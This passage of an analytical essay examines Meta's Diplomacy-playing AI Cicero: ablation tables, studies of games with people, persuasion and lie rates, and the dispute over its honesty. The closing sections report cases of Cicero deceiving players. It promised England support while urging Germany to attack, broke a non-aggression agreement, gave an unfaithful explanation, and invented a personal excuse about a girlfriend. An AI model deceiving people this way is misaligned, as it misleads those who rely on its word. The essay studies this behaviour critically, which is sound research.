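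This count probably understates the filter's value. The developers built the filter to prevent rare disasters, but in the count a slight preference for one greeting over another matters as much as a preference for keeping quiet about an attack over announcing it. They also tested the filter on scenarios that expert players had picked out, but published no figures for that test.

### From a good message to a good result

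None of these tests connects a message's rating with what happened next in the game. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* explains that rating an entire conversation instead of each turn assumes that its quality is more than the sum of its parts. This seems especially true of Diplomacy. One contradiction can undo the trust that twenty sensible messages built, and a dull confirmation may be more useful than an eloquent proposal if it gets two players' orders to match.

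A direct test would have kept the planner the same, varied the quality of the messages and measured Cicero's scores in games against people. Brown and colleagues considered many more such games impractical. Ratings were relatively easy to get because Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, who co-wrote the paper, supplied the project's Diplomacy expertise and annotations.

Later evidence suggests that a player can get good results without especially persuasive messages. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran for their 2024 study. But when it suggested a move that a human player had not been planning, the player was only about half as likely to make it as when another person made the suggestion.

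## What simulated games showed when parts were removed

Cicero's developers removed or changed parts of it and measured the effect on its score in simulated games. They used simulations because programs can play the same pairing hundreds of times, while the league games could not be replayed with a version that wrote worse messages. Planning and talking both raised the score a lot. The intents and filters that control what Cicero writes made no measurable difference to the score, although experts had rated messages better with them.

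### One agent against six copies of another

For each pairing, Brown and colleagues put one agent in games with six copies of another. The single agent played each of the seven powers 40 times, for a total of 280 games, so it got no advantage from playing strong powers more often. The games ended in 1908, like the league games. An agent as good as its opponents would average a score of 14.3%.

The six opponents were either imitation agents or Ciceros. The imitation agents drew their moves and intents from networks that predict what highly rated human players would do, and did no planning. The developers ran fewer pairings with six Ciceros because those games needed so much computing power. In live games, a single Cicero used seven machines with eight graphics processors each.

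In most of these simulations, Cicero wrote less than it did against people because it waited about as long as a person would, instead of using the short delay of the live games. The longer wait was meant to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer. Agents without it, labeled "talkative" in the table, sent about four times as many messages per game.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
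|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | not reported |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| Silent Cicero | 13.7% ± 1.2 | not reported |
| Silent Cicero that also ignores messages | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
| Cicero with a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% ± 1.5 | 8.2% ± 0.8 |
| Talkative Cicero | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
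| Talkative Cicero without intents or any filters | 52.0% ± 1.9 | not reported |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5 |
| Silent imitation agent | 1.1% ± 0.3 | not reported |
| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6% ± 1.6 | 4.8% ± 0.5 |

The ± figures appear to be standard errors. If so, chance could easily explain a 4-point difference between two versions of Cicero in the middle column.

### What planning and talking were worth

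The silent agents give the cleanest measure of planning because they send no messages that could affect the result. Against six talking imitation agents, a silent imitation agent scored 1.1% and a silent Cicero scored 13.7%, about as much as an average player, so planning added nearly 13 percentage points.

Some of Cicero's score came from self-play. When the developers replaced its value function with one trained only on human games, its score fell by about 6 points against both imitation agents and other Ciceros. That was about a fifth of its original score against the imitation agents and more than two-fifths against the other Ciceros, presumably because opponents that plan are better at exploiting a misjudged position.

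Brown and colleagues also let the policy network from self-play choose moves without planning or dialogue. It scored 20% against six imitators that coordinated their moves, compared with 13% for a network trained only by imitation. Self-play therefore improved the moves even without the planner.

Talking made an even larger difference against imitation agents. Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it stopped sending messages. Making it ignore incoming messages as well lowered its score by only another 3 points, a drop that could be chance. The developers also tested Diplodocus-High, one of the two agents that had averaged 26% and 27% against people in the tournament without dialogue. It scored only 11.3% here, so even very good moves did not make up for silence when the other six players were talking.

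### Why removing the filters did no harm

Cicero's score rose from 32.0% to 35.8% when the nonsense filters were removed, and to 35.5% when both intents and all filters were removed. The talkative version also did no worse without them. These results are unexpected if messages matter this much, because more nonsense should lose Cicero some allies.

Brown and colleagues attribute this to the number of messages. Filters reject drafts, so an agent without filters sends more messages. In the developers' plot of agents' scores against imitation agents, score and number of messages sent seemed almost perfectly correlated, and they could see no effect of what the messages said. Their explanation is that players in human games send many friendly messages to people they are cooperating with, so the imitation network learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly moves. An agent can therefore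 win the network's cooperation just by writing often.

The talkative imitation agent's results support this explanation. It chose moves and wrote messages the same way as the ordinary imitation agent, but sending more messages raised its score from 14.3% to 23.6%.

Imitation agents do respond to some of what a message says, however. Russia's false thanks misled the network because it responds to the regions a message names. But imitation agents can act on a false or nonsensical message as readily as on a sensible one, so they are a poor test of Cicero's wording.

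The gain from removing the nonsense filters could also be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. The measured effect combines any harm from extra nonsense with any benefit from extra messages. Separating them would require changing the content of the messages while keeping their number the same, and none of the published pairings does this.

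The test without intents has another problem, because it also switched off all filtering. Its score differs by 0.3 points from that of the closest comparison, the version that lacked only the nonsense filters, so there is no sign here that intents helped against imitation agents. But the version without intents also lacked the value filter and the other remaining checks, and the effects of these removals could have offset one another.

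### Opponents that plan

If the developers' explanation is right, extra messages should help much less against Ciceros, because planning makes them harder to exploit. The results fit this prediction. The talkative imitation agent gained 9.3 points against imitation agents but only 0.3 against Ciceros. Talkative Cicero scored 15.7% against six ordinary Ciceros, a difference from an even score that could be due to chance.

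In these games, then, more messages should not hide the harm done by bad ones. But Cicero without intents or filters still scored 14.5%, compared with 14.3% for the complete version. Message count does not explain this result, and Brown and colleagues offer no other explanation.

The test may have been too small. A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six Ciceros, so dialogue as a whole was worth about 4 points. If removing intents and filters spoiled one message in five, and this took away a fifth of the benefit of dialogue, Cicero would lose about 0.8 points, less than the test's standard error of 1.1. The developers would have needed about 2,100 games instead of 280 to bring the standard error down to half of that loss.

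Intents may also have helped and hurt Cicero about equally. A version without them might coordinate slightly worse with its allies but reveal less to its enemies, because it would announce its attacks as rarely as people do. The published scores can't show whether this happened.

A loss of more than about 2 percentage points seems unlikely, since the 95% interval for the version without intents or filters runs from about 12.3% to 16.7%. So in games among versions of Cicero, careful control of the wording helped much less than a good value function.

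### Replacing Cicero's messages with random ones

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of coherent messages more directly by replacing some of Cicero's with irrelevant ones. They ran 180 games among seven Ciceros. In each game, three chosen at random communicated and the other four played without messages. Games stopped after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes of communication.

The three communicating players always had the same kind of messages, and each kind had 60 games:

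- **Full English:** Cicero's normal messages.
- **Game actions only:** those of Cicero's messages in which a language-analysis program found content about game actions.
- **Random:** messages from old Diplomacy games, matched to the sender's and recipient's powers and the game year.

The game-actions condition leaves out greetings and general conversation, which can be a large part of what people write. About half of the human utterances that the researchers annotated to train the program contained no planned move. The program also made mistakes, so it probably blocked some useful messages and let some irrelevant ones through.

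The random messages were ordinary Diplomacy talk, but they had no reliable connection to the board or Cicero's plan. If coherent messages helped Ciceros coordinate, players who could send them should have gained more centers at the expense of the four silent players. Leaving four players silent was useful because if all seven had communicated equally well, their gains and losses would have largely cancelled out.

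Wongkamjan and colleagues used a linear regression to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the power each agent played. The baselines were random messages and Russia, which they describe as an average power. The best language condition, game actions only, added 0.2 supply centers (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). Neither kind of coherent message differed significantly from random ones, and they conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

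The comparison with France doesn't show that language is useless, because the interval for the best condition still allows a gain of 0.9 centers. Seven players share 34 centers, an average of about 4.9 each, so this would be a gain of nearly a fifth. It would matter even more under sum-of-squares scoring, where going from 5 centers to 5.9 raises a player's squared total by 39%.

The design also limited how much language could help. Each communicating player had two partners instead of six, and random selection could put partners on opposite sides of the map, like England and Turkey, which have little to coordinate early in a game. The baseline was also random messages, so the regression measures the benefit of coherent messages over irrelevant ones, not over silence.

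The result is compatible with the loss that Meta found when Cicero neither sent nor read messages. If a player's score rises roughly with the square of its centers, a fall from 14.3% to 10.5% corresponds to losing about 0.7 centers. With a third as many partners, the effect might be about 0.2 centers, which matches the best estimate from the 180 games. The match may well be luck, because the interval is wide and the two experiments use different baselines. Still, both results are consistent with dialogue helping Ciceros a little.

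### Why simulated partners cannot judge the language

Simulated games are more useful for testing moves than messages, because the effect of a message depends on who reads it. The rules determine the result of a move, so if Cicero leaves Paris undefended, another program can take it just as a person could.

Cicero can lose a human ally by sending a nonsensical message, but a simulated Cicero that receives one can react only in a limited way, because its value function doesn't take dialogue as input. Its imitation network could in principle copy people's reactions, but it was trained on human games, where a language model's fluent mistakes would have been rare. A simulated Cicero might therefore keep cooperating with an ally after a message that would make a person look for a different ally.

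Simulated scores would also have been a poor guide for choosing between versions of Cicero. The talkative version without intents or filters scored highest against imitation agents, at 52.0%, but it probably sent the most nonsense. By keeping the version that scored best, the developers would have selected for messages that exploit an imitation network's mistakes, even though they never trained the language model for reward. Scores from games among copies of one agent can't reveal language drift either, because the copies could share a private code.

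Measuring the value of coherent language requires human partners. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 more games with people in which Cicero could send only content about game actions, to see whether it would still win as often as in their earlier games, where it won 20 of 24. At that rate it would win about eight of ten games, but winning only six could be bad luck, so a test of this size could detect only a large drop.

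## What games against people showed

Meta tested Cicero against people in 2022 by entering it in an online league without telling the other players. Cicero did very well, but its results measured only how well the whole program played. In 2024, researchers outside Meta published results from games in which people knew about Cicero and recorded their plans before anyone wrote a message. These games provide better evidence of what the messages achieved.

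### Forty games in an anonymous league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game could finish within two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Brown and colleagues report that its mean score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents.

Cicero averaged 25.8%, and the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so its six opponents averaged 12.4% ((100 − 25.8)/6). Cicero's score was 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get. Luck is unlikely to explain this lead. In the earlier tournament without dialogue, the agents' averages had standard errors of 3 or 4 points. If Cicero's was similar, its lead over 14.3% was about three standard errors.

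Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. Brown and colleagues list it 10th of all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, it came fourth, which is the basis for the "top 10%" in Meta's announcement. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Opponents played an average of about three games each, so most of their scores are weak evidence of their skill.

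Cicero also won an eight-game tournament held as part of the league. The 21 participants could each play up to six games and were ranked by their best three results. The win is weaker evidence than the 40-game average, because only six participants played five or more games and the others had fewer chances to get three good results.

The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing an AI until the experiment was over. The developers wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. In their tournament without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, but often couldn't. The planner also relied on anonymity. It assumed that opponents expected Cicero to play like a typical person, while Cicero chose its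 moves with a very low penalty for departing from human play.

No message during the league games suggested that anyone thought they were playing an AI. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a post-game chat, but the other players in the league did not realize that Cicero was an AI.

### How much talking improved coordination

The developers also used the league games to measure whether talking helped Cicero match its orders to other people's. At the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message, they computed the orders that Cicero and Diplodocus-High, the strong agent for dialogue-free Diplomacy, would have given in the same position. The table compares these hypothetical orders with Cicero's real ones, in each case combined with the orders the other players really gave. The figures are averages per game.

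| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed a result | Supports given to other players' moves | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Cicero's plan before any dialogue that turn | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

A support move is coordinated if the supported unit makes the move. The second and fourth columns of figures count supports the player received as well as those it gave, so dividing one column by another does not give a success rate.

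Diplodocus-High gave the most support, but little of it matched what people were doing. Cicero matched its support to other players' moves better even before anyone had sent a message that turn, perhaps partly because it could still use conversations from earlier turns. Exchanging messages during the turn then raised its coordinated support moves from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, or about 21 more over all 40 games. Brown and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures.

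This comparison probably understates the effect of talking. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to move from Belgium to Holland and then persuades England to support the move. The pre-dialogue plan already contains the move, and England's real order supports it, so the table counts the support as coordinated in both of Cicero's rows. The extra 0.5 moves per game therefore come from cases where Cicero changed its own orders, and leave out cases where its messages changed another player's. The table also omits agreements to stay out of a region, since these involve no support.

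The people in these games coordinated about a third more support moves than Cicero did, although they scored less than half as much on average. Cicero tended to hold more centers, which gave it more units to coordinate, so the gap per unit was probably larger. This suggests that Cicero's high scores owed a lot to good moves.

### Why the league score cannot separate words from moves

Only the complete Cicero entered the league, so its score combines the effects of the planner, the dialogue model and the filters. To separate them, the developers would have needed league games with the same planner and different messages, or with the same dialogue model and a weaker planner.

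Comparing the league with dialogue-free Diplomacy doesn't show how much Cicero's messages helped it. Cicero's 25.8% is almost the same as the 26% and 27% that the two best agents averaged against people in the tournament without dialogue. But nobody in that tournament could talk, so an agent lost nothing by being silent. In the league, the other six players could make agreements with one another and leave a silent player out, so the similar scores don't mean that Cicero's messages had no value.

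### Twenty-four games in which people knew about Cicero

For their 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Over 24 games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. A game usually ended after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes of negotiation.

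The researchers told players in advance that a computer was taking part. They also asked the players to do several things that the league had not:

- Enter their planned orders before the conversation began.
- Mark each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral.
- Mark each message they received as true or a lie.
- Guess whether each of the other six players was human.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they also held 59% of the seats. If every player had been equally good, they would still have won about 14 games, and they would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time. The result therefore shows that Cicero was stronger, but the 83% win rate greatly overstates the advantage of a single copy.

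The number of centers held at the end is a fairer comparison. Across the seven powers, Ciceros finished with an average of 6.0 centers and people with 3.3. The gap was largest for Austria, where Ciceros averaged 7.9 and people 1.0, and very small for Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9. Some of these averages come from very few games. For example, people played England only five times.

Ciceros were in the majority in these 24 games, which may have made the games harder for people. A person who wanted an ally often had to win over a program that, according to the persuasion results below, seldom changed its plans on request. In the league, by contrast, a single Cicero had to get along with six people. The 24 games are therefore better evidence of how people and Ciceros talk to each other than of how well Cicero would do when playing mostly with people.

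### How often people identified Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the players' guesses with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of "Cicero" guesses that were right) and recall (the share of Ciceros that players identified):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. The researchers conclude that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero.

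The researchers do not compare these scores with chance, and doing so weakens their conclusion considerably. In a game with three people and four Ciceros, each person faces two people and four Ciceros. A player who labels all six opponents as Cicero has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.80. A player who tosses a coin for each opponent has the same precision and a recall of about one half, for an F-score of about 0.57. If the researchers counted Cicero as the category to detect, which seems likely, the players' scores rose from about what coin tosses would give to about what labeling everyone as Cicero would give.

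Players may well have learned to recognise Cicero during the game, but the same rise could occur if they became more suspicious of everybody. They also were not very confident that they could identify the AIs. Of 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that the player could identify all of them, and 33% disagreed.

People may have suspected so many opponents here and almost none in the league for several reasons, most obviously because the researchers asked them. A league player had no reason to look for a machine, and Meta could count a suspicion only if the player chose to mention it. League players might also have attributed strange messages to haste. Brown and colleagues suggest that Cicero's mistakes escaped notice because of the time pressure and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. In the 24 games, players had ten minutes per turn instead of five, and Ciceros sent nearly twice as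 many messages per seat as people did, about 205 per game compared with 107. Because the two studies differed in all these ways, their results cannot show how much the longer turns mattered.

### Finding promises in the messages

To check whether players kept their promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues extracted planned moves from more than 27,000 messages. They trained a parser, a program that translates each message into abstract meaning representation, the graph notation described earlier. Annotators translated 8,878 human utterances by hand to provide examples for training and testing it. Only 598 of these utterances fully described a move. Players often leave out a unit's type or starting location because the other player can see the board.

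The researchers scored the parser from 0 to 100 by how closely its graphs matched the annotators' graphs. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8, and training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9. Giving the parser each message's sender and recipient, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with full names, raised it to 66.6, so the parser still got a good part of many messages wrong.

Once the parser has found a move *a* in a message, the rest is a comparison of lists:

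- A player breaks a commitment if the player promised *a* and *a* is not among that player's final orders.
- A sender persuades a recipient if the sender suggested *a*, *a* was not among the recipient's initial orders, and *a* is among the recipient's final orders.

In the researchers' example, England suggests that Germany move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany then attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had originally planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it. To determine what a player had originally planned, the researchers used the orders people entered before talking and the intents Cicero had logged.

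Experts checked the program's results on about 4,800 messages. They found 28 broken commitments. The program had detected 20 of these and wrongly flagged 19 other messages, so its recall was 71% and its precision 51%. It did better on persuasion, with 72% recall and 81% precision.

In one false alarm, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia into Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if dislodged. The parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia. The program also misses promises that name no move, such as an agreement to form an alliance, and it uses only the previous message as context.

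### Lies, broken commitments and persuasion

The table shows the results by sender and recipient. A dash means that nobody could supply the mark, because only people marked messages.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient marked as a lie | Broken commitments detected | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
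| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | – | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | – | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people lied to Ciceros at a rate of 3.7% and to each other at a rate of 0.6%, but they divide both counts of lies by all 7,395 messages that people sent. People wrote to Ciceros more than twice as often as to other people. The table instead divides each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient, which reduces the ratio between the two rates from about six to less than three.

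People lied to Cicero about as often as players lie to each other in all-human games. In the all-human games that Peskov and colleagues collected, senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. The unusual figure may therefore be the 2.0% between people in the 2024 study, who perhaps trusted each other more when playing among machines. That figure is more surprising because the study used a broader definition of a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more than to each other because they believed it doesn't hold grudges.

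Recipients suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected other people, but their suspicions were unreliable. Recipients marked 162 messages between people as lies, and only five of them were. A random selection of 162 messages would be expected to include three lies. Cicero's 14.4% suspicion rate therefore better reflects what people thought of it than how often it misled them.

The senders' marks do not agree well with the experts either. In a sample of 1,611 messages, players had marked 75 of their own as lies, and the experts agreed about only three. The experts also counted 13 lies that the players had not marked. A change of mind may explain some of these disagreements. For example, France told Germany it would keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and later moved there. Disagreements in the opposite direction can also arise because many lies don't concern moves.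 According to *Should I Trust You?*, only 286 of the 842 lies in the all-human games did.

By the researchers' measure, Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but it also sent far more messages, many of which may have contained no promise. The program detected about 1.3 broken commitments per Cicero player per game and 1.4 per human player. About half of the detections were probably wrong, so neither comparison is precise. Whether Cicero's broken promises should count as deception is a separate dispute.

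The results on persuasion are more reliable, because the program detected it more accurately. About 8% of messages from both people and Ciceros were attempts at persuasion, so there were roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 by Ciceros on people. The gap between 21.1% and 10.9% is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of that size.

Cicero's wording may not be the only reason people rejected its suggestions. Those who suspected they were talking to a machine may have ignored suggestions they would have accepted from a person. Players may also have noticed that Cicero proposes whichever plausible move is best for itself. People had little success persuading Cicero too, at 8.6%. This fits the design of the planner, which changes Cicero's move only if the alternative is worth about as much or more.

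The survey also suggests that people found Cicero hard to work with. In about 29% of responses, players agreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and in 52% they disagreed. For plans with other players generally, the figures were 33% and 31%. In just 14% of responses, players agreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs.

### Giving Cicero's words to human players

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Cicero's words separately from its moves. They built an adviser called PHOLUS, which shows a player the moves and messages Cicero would choose in the player's position. In 12 games with 41 people, the program randomly gave each player advice about moves, advice about messages, both or neither on each turn. They then used a regression to estimate how each kind of advice affected the number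 of centers a player gained or lost that turn.

Players who received both kinds of advice did best, and those who received only move advice did slightly better than those who received none. Players who received only message advice did worse than the model's baseline. Cicero's message advice seems to have helped only when combined with its move advice.

The effects were small, and players rarely used Cicero's suggested messages as written. Novices accepted 32.6% of the move advice and 6.3% of the message advice, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. Some players rewrote suggested messages in their own words, and others may have learned from reading them. In the survey, players said the message advice was useful for quick, simple communication but inadequate for complex or specific plans. So the experiment mostly tested whether Cicero's drafts helped people who wrote their own messages.

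Ciceros also played in these games and won eight of the 12. If each of the 41 people filled one seat, Ciceros held about half the seats and would have won about six games with average play. The two extra wins could easily be luck.

### What the researchers concluded

Brown and colleagues conclude that Cicero combined planning and dialogue well enough to cooperate and negotiate with people at a strong human level, but Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. They base this on the persuasion results and on their 180 simulated games, in which coherent messages made no significant difference. They describe Cicero's communication as transactional, while the best human players build alliances.

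Jonathan May, a member of the second team, put it more strongly. According to Lee's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article for May's research institute, he called what Cicero writes over a game "garbage" and said it does not reflect what Cicero is doing. His team's data do not support the second claim. Their program flagged fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages as containing a commitment that Cicero then broke, a lower rate than for people. Messages can still be vague, repetitive or irrelevant without breaking a promise, and the survey suggests that many players found Cicero's unhelpful.

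Both conclusions can be true if they use different standards. Cicero communicated well enough for people in the league to cooperate with it and mistake it for a person. The later games suggest that it persuaded people less often than another person would, and that its planning made up for this. Neither study tested the day-long turns that many online games use, which give players time to negotiate in much more detail. Brown and colleagues expected such games to be harder for Cicero.

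### The limits Meta named

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that misdescribed the game, contradicted its plans or were poor strategy. They also name two limits that better filtering would not remove.

Cicero modeled only how dialogue affected the current turn's actions, not how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game.

The intents were also too simple for the planner to make Cicero ask a question because the answer would be valuable, explain a move to keep an ally from feeling threatened, or reveal a secret at a useful moment. Cicero did ask questions and give reasons, but only by imitating people.

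Later research suggests that relationships matter to success in games between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a language model to label the negotiating tactics in about 4,000 such games. Messages that discussed moves, built rapport or offered reassurance were among the best predictors of success. This doesn't prove that friendly messages cause success, since players whose alliances are going well probably write more of them. To use rapport deliberately, a planner would have to predict when a friendly message will make an ally more loyal.

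## Whether Cicero was honest

Brown and colleagues write that they reached human-level play, in a game where dishonesty is common, by having the planner control Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues later went through transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar". The two groups disagree partly about what Cicero did and partly about what counts as honesty.

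### What the developers claimed

The claim that Cicero was honest depends mainly on one design choice. When Cicero writes to another player, the dialogue model's input includes the action Cicero currently plans to play. Brown and colleagues say this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". For the same reason, the planner chooses a single action for Cicero, rather than a range of likely ones, before Cicero sends any message.

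This covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. The planner doesn't consider later turns, so a promise such as "I'll stay out of the Channel next year" neither matches nor contradicts any plan Cicero has.

Brown and colleagues also do not quantify "largely". The closest figure comes from their test of the intent-correspondence filter, in which about 0.9% of the messages that passed still contradicted the plan. At that rate, about 48 of Cicero's 5,277 league messages would have contradicted its plan, or slightly more than one per game. This is a rough estimate, because the test used messages from an early version of Cicero and not every mismatch is a false promise. Still, the developers' figures suggest that Cicero sent some false messages in the league games.

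Park and colleagues quote one of the developers, Mike Lewis, as making a stronger claim in 2022, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Meta AI was more cautious in its announcement, saying that the filters check messages for consistency with the intents and giving an example of Cicero contradicting itself.

### Four ways to mislead a player

Critics and defenders of Cicero often fail to distinguish between four kinds of behaviour. In the table's examples, Cicero plays Germany and ends up attacking France in Burgundy.

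| Behaviour | Example | What works against it | What allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying something false about the current plan | "I will hold in Munich", when the plan is already to attack | The true plan in the model's input, the training labels, the intent-correspondence filter | Mistakes by the dialogue model that the filter misses |
| Changing the plan without saying so | Cicero promises to hold, gets an offer from England and attacks | A small penalty for moves that don't fit the conversation | Replanning after every message |
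| Keeping quiet about an attack | Cicero asks France about Italy, or doesn't write at all | Very little | The value filter, the message scheduler, the dialogue model's choice of subject |
| Inventing personal details | Cicero says it was away at dinner | A list of about 100 blocked words and phrases | Imitation of human small talk |

The developers worked mostly on preventing false statements about the current plan. Meta trained only the intent model on a "truthful" part of the data, though Park and colleagues write that this was true of Cicero as a whole. The dialogue model also learned from the lies in the data, and each labelling failure gave it an example of lying to copy.

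When Cicero changes its plan, nothing makes it correct an earlier promise. The message scheduler doesn't receive the plan, so a change of plan can't prompt a new message. In the league games, a separate machine wrote to each player. If an offer from Germany changed Cicero's plan while one machine was writing to England, England could receive a promise that was true when the machine began writing it but false by the time it was sent.

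Of the four behaviors, the developers wanted only keeping quiet about an attack, and they built the value filter partly to encourage it. Whether this is dishonest depends on whether dishonesty requires saying something untrue. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top Diplomacy players deliberately deceive without ever doing so.

An intent consists of orders, so conditioning Cicero's messages on a true intent doesn't prevent it from inventing personal details, in a remark about dinner, for example.

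### The transcripts

The best-known case comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

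Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and say that Cicero never intended to keep its promise. They argue that Cicero didn't change its mind, because it approached England only after agreeing with Germany on the attack.

Their argument rules out an honest alliance that later went wrong, but it leaves at least three other explanations:

- Cicero changed its plan twice. It replanned after every message, so it could have switched from helping Germany to supporting England and back again within minutes.
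- The dialogue model wrote a promise that contradicted its intent, and the filter missed it.
- The machine writing to England was working from a different plan than the machine writing to Germany.

The messages alone can't show which of these happened. To find out, one would need to see the intent that the dialogue model received when it wrote to England.

None of these explanations involves a plan to deceive England, and it is hard to see how Cicero could have made one. The planner compares orders for the current turn, and the value filter scores one draft to one player at a time. No part of the program evaluates a sequence such as winning England's trust and then sending Germany in.

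Imitation of human players is enough to explain even the most striking evidence, the message that says outright that England has a false belief. The dialogue model's input includes Cicero's conversations with all six other players, and a person who had just promised England support and now wanted Germany to attack might well write that sentence.

Park and colleagues deliberately define deception without reference to the deceiver's beliefs or goals, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. The North Sea messages fit the part about false beliefs, since Cicero promised England support while urging Germany to attack. But "premeditated" and "never intended" describe what happened inside the program, which the messages don't establish. Park and colleagues also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win this game, with more than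 twice as many territories as the runner-up. One game can't show whether Cicero would have done worse with honest messages.

In a second case from the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep free of units, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. An unannounced change of plan explains this well. The value function gives no weight to keeping an agreement for its own sake, so the planner would choose the attack once it looked sufficiently better. If the agreement was meant to last beyond the current turn, Cicero had no plan for keeping it that long when it agreed.

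In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues describe this reply as Cicero explaining its deception. The attack shows that Cicero broke the agreement, but not whether it already planned to when it agreed.

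Cicero's explanation is arguably more misleading than the attack. The dialogue model doesn't receive the planner's calculations, so it could only write a reason that a person might give. That reason may have been right by luck, since the planner does try to predict attacks. Cicero's reply to Russia seems to fit a separate category that Park and colleagues call unfaithful reasoning, in which a language model's explanation doesn't reflect the real causes of its output.

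In the remaining case, Cicero told a plain falsehood. Its computers went down for ten minutes, and when Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues credit the example to Emily Dinan, one of the developers. They suggest that the lie may have made the player trust Cicero more by making it seem human.

Cicero's message explaining an absence may have made it seem human, but the program had no way to aim for that effect. The value filter could have favoured the message only if it changed the player's predicted moves for the turn. More likely, Cicero produced it because people often explain absences this way, and the list of blocked phrases didn't catch it. The developers also share responsibility for the impression that Cicero was human, because they hid its identity in the league.

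### How Meta replied

Park and colleagues published their paper in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024), Meta did not contest the claim about Cicero's deceptions. It said that Cicero was "purely a research project", that its models were trained only to play Diplomacy and that the company had no plans to use the research in its products. Meta's response addressed concerns about how the technology might be used, but not whether "largely honest" was accurate.

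The developers' own paper contains a better defence. Brown and colleagues had acknowledged in 2022 that Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans. In their supplement, they warn that a conversational agent may learn to manipulate people by nudging them towards an objective, and that similar technology could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them. They argue that any manipulation through Cicero's intents is limited to plans in a board game. That is true of the intents, but the message about the girlfriend was a false statement about the world outside the game, and no intent controlled it.

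### Whether honest parts can deceive together

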